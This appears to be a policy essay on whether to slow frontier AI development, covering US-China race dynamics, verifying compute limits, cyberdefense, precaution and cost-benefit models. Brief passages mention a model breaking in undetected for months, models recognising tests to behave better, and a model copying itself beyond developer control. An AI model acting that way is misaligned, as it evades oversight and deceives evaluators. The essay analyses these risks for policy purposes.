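Now a country that expects the other to slow down does better by slowing too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because neither country wants to slow alone. Let *p* be the chance that China slows. Slowing gives the United States 3*p* on average, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better if *p* is more than one half.

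How much the United States must trust China to slow down depends heavily on the value of a reckless win. If that win is worth 2.5, the United States has to be more than two-thirds sure that China will slow, and if it is worth 3 or more, no amount of trust is enough. Two people who agree about Beijing's character can therefore still disagree about slowing down, if only one of them thinks the winner would control its AI. Lowry is consistent, since he doubts that AI would turn on people. Someone who believed Hubinger's estimate of the danger would find the first table much harder to defend.

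Inspections can change the result even in the first table. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *d*, and if they do, both countries race. Cheating on a partner who slows is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from slowing too once *d* is above one third. Inspectors could miss more than half of all cheating and a country would still do better by slowing. But they have to catch it early enough for the other country to recover, which is hard in a field that moves this fast.

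The tables also leave out a choice that a country in the lead has, which is to slow down a little and stay ahead.

### How big is the American lead?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said Chinese companies were about six months behind American ones, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Around that time Epoch AI measured a similar gap, averaging about seven months since 2023. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that by July Anthropic was telling Washington that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly. Anthropic blamed unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has a reason to complain, since it competes with those rivals. American models were still some months ahead in December.

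A six-month lead is a bigger advantage than it used to be. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long.

A six-month lead still gives American companies little room to slow down alone. If they moved at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in a year. At three-quarters speed, it would last two years. It might last longer if Chinese progress depends on distilling American models, since there would be less to copy.

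Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that "lead" is too vague a word. One country might have the best model while the other puts AI into more factories and weapons. A Chinese system that could break into American infrastructure undetected would be a serious threat, but a Chinese model topping a leaderboard for a few weeks would not. Bauschard also cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, although sources count them differently.

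Data centers need chips, and the best AI chips are American designs. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. In a paper imagining two outcomes for 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies should above all avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

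### Amodei's answer

Amodei accepts much more of the China argument than his critics on the right usually acknowledge. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger," and that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centers abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected these measures to widen the democracies' lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years," according to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

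In November Amodei repeated that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He still wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." Some conservatives also favor both AI safety measures and export controls. Humans First, a conservative-led group that supports stronger AI guardrails, included export controls and visa restrictions in its "America First AI Policy" (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

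This is a reasonable reply to the charge that slowing down means surrender. But Amodei also said that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and a lead of about six months does not give that much time. The rest has to come from very effective export controls or from Chinese cooperation.

Seeking China's cooperation may conflict with trying to hold it back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei was contradicting himself by attempting both. Bauschard warns that if leaders in Beijing believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or American AI projects to prevent it.

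Reagan also applied pressure while negotiating, so doing both isn't hopeless. But from 1981 he offered not to deploy the new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Amodei wants to keep the export controls during the talks, and it is less clear what China would get in return for slowing down.

### What Beijing has said and done

China's first response was hostile. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls to slow down as "fearmongering," and the commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI." In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) thought this reflected the rivalry between the two countries more than a permanent position. They thought Beijing might reconsider if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

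Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI." Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

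A hotline would be well worth having because it could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country builds. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, advised against expecting a treaty but said the two sides should start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does in some respects. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on what the chatbots may produce, and many have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. That same month, a Chinese standards body published a non-binding safety framework that lists loss of human control among the risks. In July 2025, Premier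 Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI.

Much of this is censorship, and a government that wants obedient chatbots may not care about the dangers that worry Amodei. Proposing a world organization also takes little commitment. But the rules show that Beijing is willing to make its AI companies wait for approval, so it could probably enforce a limit if it wanted one. They are weak evidence of whether the Chinese military would obey a limit in its secret work.

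### Could inspectors check a limit?

Lowry's distrust of an agreement is most persuasive on verification, because nobody has ever inspected another country's AI development. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

Most proposals begin with chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and the largest training projects use enormous numbers of them in buildings that may draw as much electricity as a city. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

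- Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on.
- Developers would keep records of each training project, so that inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched what the developer had declared.
- Governments would track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a company used 1% of a data center's chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

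Sampling does nothing about a data center that inspectors don't know exists. Satellite images would probably reveal the power lines and cooling equipment of a very large one, but a smaller one could look like an ordinary warehouse. Smaller data centers also become more useful every year, because models need less computing power as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 80,000 chips would need only 10,000 two years later, so a fixed limit on computing power would soon allow models as capable as the ones it was meant to prevent.

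Secrecy is another obstacle. An inspector who can see enough to verify a training project may also see enough to steal its methods, and neither government would want the other's engineers inside its best laboratory. Amodei's outside evaluators avoid this problem within the United States, but China would be unlikely to accept people chosen by Anthropic. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* would have an international body do the work using arms-control methods, which inspectors designed for rivals who did not trust each other.

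The "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI would be the hardest to check. Counting chips can show how much computing a company does, but it can't easily show whether a person or an AI system thought of the experiments. So Lowry is probably right that the United States could not verify a broad limit on AI research if it signed one today. His argument is weaker for a limit on the very largest training projects, which would leave much more physical evidence.

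### AI as a defense against AI

Lowry also argued that people will need AI to protect themselves from malicious uses of it. Amodei agrees, and wrote in November that AI is likely to be "among our best tools" against systems that people build carelessly or misuse. They disagree about whether defenders need AI to develop at full speed.

In October, security researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about two-thirds of the web. Several European governments took websites offline to fix them. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, cited this as a case where AI may have prevented serious harm. The example is fair, though she points out that criminals could have run the same search.

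A contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested defense more systematically. In the August 2025 final, the teams' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. The UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which models broke into simulated networks, are less useful for comparing attack with defense because no defenders took part.

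Defenders have some advantages. A software company can search its own code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every customer. But an attacker needs only one way in, and customers are slow to install fixes. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, computers in about 150 countries still lacked the update, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable them, including many in British hospitals.

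AI can find software flaws and write patches much faster than a hospital can install them. Suppose a new model finds a flaw on a million machines, and each month the owners patch half of those still exposed. About 16,000 machines are still vulnerable if attackers get an equally good model six months later, compared with 250,000 if they get one after two months.

The American lead over Chinese models matters even without a war, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, including criminals. The lead is therefore roughly how long defenders have the better tools to themselves. This is a good argument against slowing the leading American companies while everyone else catches up, but not against a slowdown that includes the Chinese companies. Developers could also provide the extra time without faster research by giving defenders each new model some months before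 its general release.

On present evidence, neither side clearly gains more overall. A large software company with good engineers probably gains from having AI search its code, while a small water utility with old equipment and no security staff probably loses. Faster progress would not fix that, because the utility can't install repairs quickly.

The argument is even weaker for the killer virus Lowry described. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first Americans outside clinical trials did not receive it until December, and people in many poorer countries waited far longer. Testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. A better model for designing vaccines would have saved only a few days, though AI might shorten testing and manufacturing too.

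## How much precaution does uncertainty justify?

Nobody knows how likely AI is to kill everyone, and both sides appeal to that uncertainty. People who want a slowdown see it as a reason to delay development until researchers know more. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, before he joined the White House, Dean Ball thought it unwise to halt a promising technology "based purely on speculation." Even legislators who do nothing are making a choice before the question is settled.

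### Two versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of proof does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted its best-known wording in the Rio Declaration of 1992. That wording covers only "cost-effective measures," so a government could follow it and still decide that slowing AI would cost too much. People who favor carrying on with AI development can therefore accept this weak form of the principle while conceding very little.

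A group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 proposed a much stronger form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Under this rule, an AI company would have to show that its next model was safe before building it. Oakeshott's conservative also puts the burden of proof on the innovator.

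In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objected that the strong form "leads in no direction at all," because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A rule against creating any risk would, for example, forbid both approving drugs and delaying them. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, held up the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence of its safety, and the drug went on to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. But if a regulator holds up a good drug for the same reason, patients die waiting for it.

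Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and miss others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture a murderous AI, but it is hard to picture a particular patient who dies because a cure came two years late.

Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form allows some risk and considers trade-offs, but makes companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a good defense where a company can do the research, as with a pesticide. But nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, so requiring proof would for now amount to a ban.

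Sunstein later proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can put reliable probabilities on it, he thinks it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, as long as this doesn't require giving up too much or create another catastrophic risk. AI seems to meet the first two conditions, but restraint may not meet the last, because Lowry and others believe it would create a catastrophic risk from China.

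### Permission by default

Adam Thierer started from the opposite default in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems after they appear. The United States treated the early internet roughly this way. Nobody needed a license to start a search engine or an online shop, and customers who were cheated could complain or sue.

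Permissionless innovation works well when people can correct mistakes afterward. It also has an exception for serious harm, so Thierer could support restraint without giving up his principle if he were convinced that AI might cause such harm.

Marc Andreessen leaves less room for exceptions. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder." He named the precautionary principle as an enemy and blamed it for holding back nuclear power. Nuclear power is a good example of caution doing harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its reactors and burned more coal instead. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

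But Andreessen's claim about AI is too broad. Cancer researchers could keep using today's models while companies delayed the next ones, and a specialized program for designing drugs need not be a frontier model. New drugs also have to go through years of trials. Some benefits would still arrive later, and some people would die who might have lived. Andreessen is right to count those deaths, but he leaves out the people a slowdown might save.

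### When a year's delay is worth it

A simple calculation can count both groups. Suppose restraint costs C, a catastrophe would cost L, and restraint lowers the chance of the catastrophe from *p* to *q*. Restraint is worth its cost if

(*p* − *q*) × L > C, or *p* − *q* > C/L.

If a one-year delay means AI saves 20 million fewer lives, and extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, then C/L is about 0.24%. On average, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points.

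The 20 million is an invented figure. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or about 62 million a year, so it assumes that AI would prevent nearly a third of all deaths. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Loss in a catastrophe | Threshold (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.24 |
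| AI would prevent every death | 62 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.76 |
| AI would save few people at first | 1 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.01 |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 20 million lives | 820 million lives | 2.4 |
| Counting years of life, with 15 left for each person AI would save and 40 for the average person | 300 million years | 328 billion years | 0.09 |

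Even if AI could end death immediately, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth it. So the result depends mostly on whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by close to that much. To be worthwhile, the delay in the starting example has to remove only about a fortieth of the risk if Hubinger's 10% is right, or about a quarter if the true figure is 1%. Anyone who puts the risk at 0.2% should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

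The 8.2 billion lives at stake can't justify a delay that doesn't reduce the risk to them. A delay might not reduce the risk if safety researchers had nothing useful to study in the extra time, or if companies outside the agreement caught up. It could even increase the risk if a more reckless company or country took the lead. Supporters of a slowdown therefore need to explain what people would do with the time. Amodei claimed that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger, but nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes AI.

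### Choices that nobody can reverse

The calculation above leaves out what people might learn while they wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a piece of wilderness and developing it. A country that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it can't easily restore the valley after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if people expect to learn more.

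Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case releasing it is worth 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it costs 300. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

on average, so release looks sensible. But suppose that a year of testing would show which kind of system it is, and that the delay costs 10. The company would then release the system only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70.

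Waiting loses its advantage if the tests would reveal nothing, since the company would lose 10 by delaying and still face the same gamble. It also loses its advantage if the company can recall a dangerous system after it has done only 10 worth of harm, because releasing it now is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. Thierer's approach makes good sense in that case, for example when a chatbot gives bad tax advice and the company can correct it. But a company can't recall a model that thousands of strangers have already downloaded.

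Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die during a delay, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Unlike extinction, though, a ban could be reversed by a later government.

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, studied what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. His 2009 paper was about climate change, but he listed runaway computer systems among a few comparable dangers. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster means an average loss of $100 billion, a 2% chance of a $10 trillion disaster means $200 billion, and a 0.4% chance of a $100 trillion disaster means $400 billion, so the rarest disaster matters most. Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail. If the pattern continued forever, the average loss would be infinite, and no price would be too high for preventing such disasters.

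William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result needs special assumptions. Measuring harm in lives lost also avoids it, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Weitzman's more modest point still holds. A government that plans only for the most likely outcome may ignore most of the harm it should expect, and a short record without disasters is weak evidence of how fat the tail is.

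### Growth, long life and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk of extinction people might accept in return for AI's benefits. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income makes people better off by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer if they survived, but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead, they should never start using AI.

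Most economists think extra income loses its value faster than that. They measure the speed with a number, γ (gamma), which is 1 in the example above and usually higher in their models. In a second model, Jones assumed that the danger comes all at once, when people start using AI, and calculated the largest risk worth taking:

| Value of γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
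|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite income would raise the limit only to 7.1% when γ is 2, because someone who can already buy everything gains little from more money. Halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in the model, has a much larger effect because people would be risking their lives to gain more years of life. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore too high to accept for growth alone if γ is 2 or 3, but people might accept it for very good medicine.

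That result doesn't justify hurrying, because Jones compared using AI with never using it. Someone who could have the same medicine two years later at half the risk would have good reason to wait, and Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk is still falling. In *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), Houlden added pauses to the model. A 2025 correction showed that a coding error had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

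In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies would go on developing AI. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national output a year on making AI safer would usually be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States, that is nearly $300 billion a year. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. His main example assumes, without data, that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. Still, people who favor carrying on with AI could accept a large safety research budget much more easily than a slowdown.

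### When to launch a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make people afraid of superintelligence, but in 2026 he argued against waiting very long for it. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that worked as intended would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it if

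(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom isn't recommending that anyone take such a bet. The limit is so high because the only alternative in this version is never to launch. If people can launch later, they can have the 1,400 years either way, and the main loss from a delay is the lives of those who die waiting.

His formula for the best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. It counts only people alive today and gives their future years full weight.

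| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 10% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

Slow research can make waiting pointless, and very fast research soon removes the need to wait. But the formula probably makes the delays too short, because Bostrom assumes for simplicity that one person in 40 dies each year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. If the risk starts at 10%, research has to remove about a fifth of it in the first year to justify any wait under his assumption, but only about 6% of it at the real death rate.

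In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers would learn fastest at that stage because they could study the system itself. Amodei likewise thought that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. But a company with a finished superintelligence would be under enormous pressure to use it, and the system might already be dangerous to study.

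Bostrom wrote in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. People who also care about future generations have more to lose from extinction, and ordinary deaths during a delay matter less by comparison. But they also have to consider other threats to humanity, such as engineered plagues, that a superintelligence might prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to reduce the total danger if the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks. If those add up to 0.1% a year, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset them. Taking some risk can make sense even on this view. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could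 be worth taking.

In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's argument implies that older people should usually want an earlier launch, but Häggström, who is 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Invented numbers and Pascal's mugger

All these models need probabilities that nobody has. Jones admits that the yearly risks in his first model are "completely made up." Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" and thinks they wrongly assume that people would be powerless to step in. He points out, for example, that several people have to act before a country can launch a nuclear weapon, and that most large banks keep backup records disconnected from their networks. Facts like these should lower anyone's estimate of the danger.

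But people who refuse to give a number still act as if they had one. Someone who accepts that a year's delay would halve the risk but lead to 20 million deaths, and who rejects the delay, is betting that the risk is below about 0.5%. It is fair to ask why they are so confident. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates are opinions, and the record of failed alarms is a reason to discount them. If the true risk is a tenth of what the researchers said, a year's delay would have to remove between a quarter and a half of it to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect from one year of research.

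Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also give misleading results when the chance is tiny and the stakes are vast. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But the mugger can keep raising his offer until even a minuscule chance of getting the money seems worth more than the wallet.

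Arguments about extinction can give enormous value to a tiny reduction in risk if they count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, then cutting its probability by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. Supporters of almost any regulation could claim that it reduces the risk by that much, and nobody could check whether they were right.

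Counting only people alive today removes most of the problem. A year's delay that cut the risk by one in a million would then save 8,200 lives on average but lose 20 million, so it wouldn't be justified by this calculation. A 10% or even 1% chance isn't tiny anyway, and people buy insurance against house fires that are much less likely. The promise of AI can also resemble the mugger's offer. Someone who accepted a 97% chance of immediate death for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years would be letting an enormous reward outweigh nearly everything else.

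### The danger of enforcing a halt

Someone would have to enforce a halt, and that power could itself be dangerous. Ball opposed a government "kill switch" for AI because officials would come under political pressure to use it and hackers might gain control of it. He could imagine only one remotely plausible route to doom, in which a central institution controlled AI research and nobody else had AI powerful enough to fight back. Bostrom fears that the authority needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that an exemption for national security would move research into military programs. Better chips and methods could also accumulate during a pause, he warns, and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

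These dangers belong in the calculation. Suppose a worldwide halt cut the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but added a 3-point chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny were half as bad as extinction, the halt would still have a net benefit equivalent to cutting extinction risk by half a point, which is above the 0.24-point threshold for a year. If tyranny were just as bad as extinction, the halt would do more harm than good.

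Carrying on could also concentrate power, since a company or government that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. The danger from enforcement depends on what a government enforces. A worldwide ban would need inspectors in every large data center, while a rule that companies report serious accidents would need a small office and some penalties. Ball himself wanted the federal government to know where the very largest data centers were, who worked there and broadly what they did, so that it could act quickly in an emergency.

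### Between a halt and no restraint

A reader who commented on Ball's article suggested milder measures, including incident reporting, outside audits, liability and rules that apply only if AI reaches certain levels of danger. These measures, together with testing before release, would leave most AI development alone.

Incident reporting should be the easiest precaution for advocates of carrying on to accept. Anyone who wants to handle harms as they appear needs to know when they appear, and Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models. Aviation has had a reporting system since 1976, which lets American pilots report their mistakes to NASA and get some protection from penalties. If a similar system for AI cost $1 billion a year, it would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point, so supporting it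 doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction.

Testing before release needs more justification because it takes time. A delay of 30 days, the longest the Trump administration has asked for, is about a twelfth of a year, so in the starting example it has to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points to be worthwhile. Good tests could cut it by far more. In one of Bostrom's models, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. Passing one test lowers the average risk estimate from 50% to about 20%. Real tests are less informative if models can recognize them and behave better, as Anthropic has acknowledged they might. Lowry could accept tests of whether models can help people make biological weapons, since he agrees that society will need safeguards against misuse. He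 would probably object if officials could delay a model indefinitely.

David Sacks already supports liability. To deal with disasters too large for a company to pay for, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an AI agent did $10 million of damage and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 billion, the company would owe another $100 million. Charging companies for the risk while they can still pay would give them a reason to prevent the larger disaster. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and companies would dispute their estimates.

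A conditional pause is the hardest of these measures for someone who favors carrying on to accept. Companies or governments would agree in advance on a danger sign, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, and stop certain work if it appeared. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they voluntarily put off some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. Officials later relaxed the rules as the dangers turned out to be smaller than feared. So a pause need not be permanent, although those biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

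Agreeing on the danger sign beforehand also keeps people from changing it later. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* advised policymakers to concentrate on more urgent harms. It argued that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician, so there was "still plenty of time" to make superintelligence safe. By November 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, by METR's estimate, so anyone who wanted to carry on for Brookings' reason now needs a different one. Andreessen would presumably reject any conditional pause, because he objects to any deceleration. Thierer's rule allows restraint once there is a compelling case of serious harm, so he could accept a conditional pause if the danger sign was specific enough and the pause ended on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it.
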